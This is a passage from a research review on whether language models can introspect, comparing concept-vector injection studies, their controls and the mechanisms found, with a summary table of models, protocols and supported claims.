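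Other results count against the simplest explanations. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain. Loss of confidence could explain why opposite vectors work, but it should not raise the probability of a "yes" above 50 per cent, and the average detection rate was 66.1 per cent among the 242 concepts they classed as successfully detected.

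They also traced a possible mechanism. Some features in the later layers support a default "no", and earlier features suppress them when an injection disturbs the activations. The base model lacks this circuit. An injection can change the answer through this circuit, but the effect may not be specific to questions about injection. That depends on whether the later features also support "no" on unrelated questions.

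### Detecting an injection or anything unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what a successful detection would mean. In experiments with only ordinary and injected trials, the model's state is unusual on exactly the injected trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

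Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar confusion about the cause. Their model performed about as well when the prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. However, they point out that a manipulative prompt also changes a model's activations. A model that fails to distinguish the two manipulations may therefore have access to the change but be uncertain about its source.

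Even a model that detected injections perfectly might not monitor its own state in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind. They give the example of a rule that reports an alteration whenever an activation exceeds a certain length, which could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the system's own thoughts. Showing that a model responds to anomalies requires controls with matched baselines, and showing that it monitors itself also requires evidence about how it produces its report.

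### What each study establishes

| Study | Models and protocol | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1; vector active throughout the response | The models report and name some injected concepts, while answers to unrelated questions rarely change to "yes" |
| *Introspection or confusion?* | Small open-weight models, mainly Mistral 22B; vector at the last token | The injection question and an arithmetic question respond similarly |
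| *Detecting the Disturbance* | Llama 3.1 8B; vector on selected sentences | Yes/no answers show no specific effect, but the model can locate some early-layer injections |
| Hahami and colleagues | Six Llama and Gemma models; vector on selected sentences | Models from about 2 billion parameters can locate injections at favourable settings |
| *Introspection or Entropy* | 14 open-weight models; vector active at the answer | Baselines predict much of the shift, and matching the named concept makes no clear difference |
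| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B; vector removed before the question | Some prompts reveal a large effect on the injection question, and information about the concept persists |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B; vector active during the question and usually the response | The models often report an injection without naming it correctly, and more often than related controls at some layers |
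| Macar and colleagues | Mainly post-trained Gemma3-27B; concept vectors at one layer | Detection involves several directions and the suppression of a default "no" |
| Singh and colleagues | Four open-weight models; injections compared with manipulative prompts | Reports of injection do not reliably distinguish altered activations from unusual prompts |
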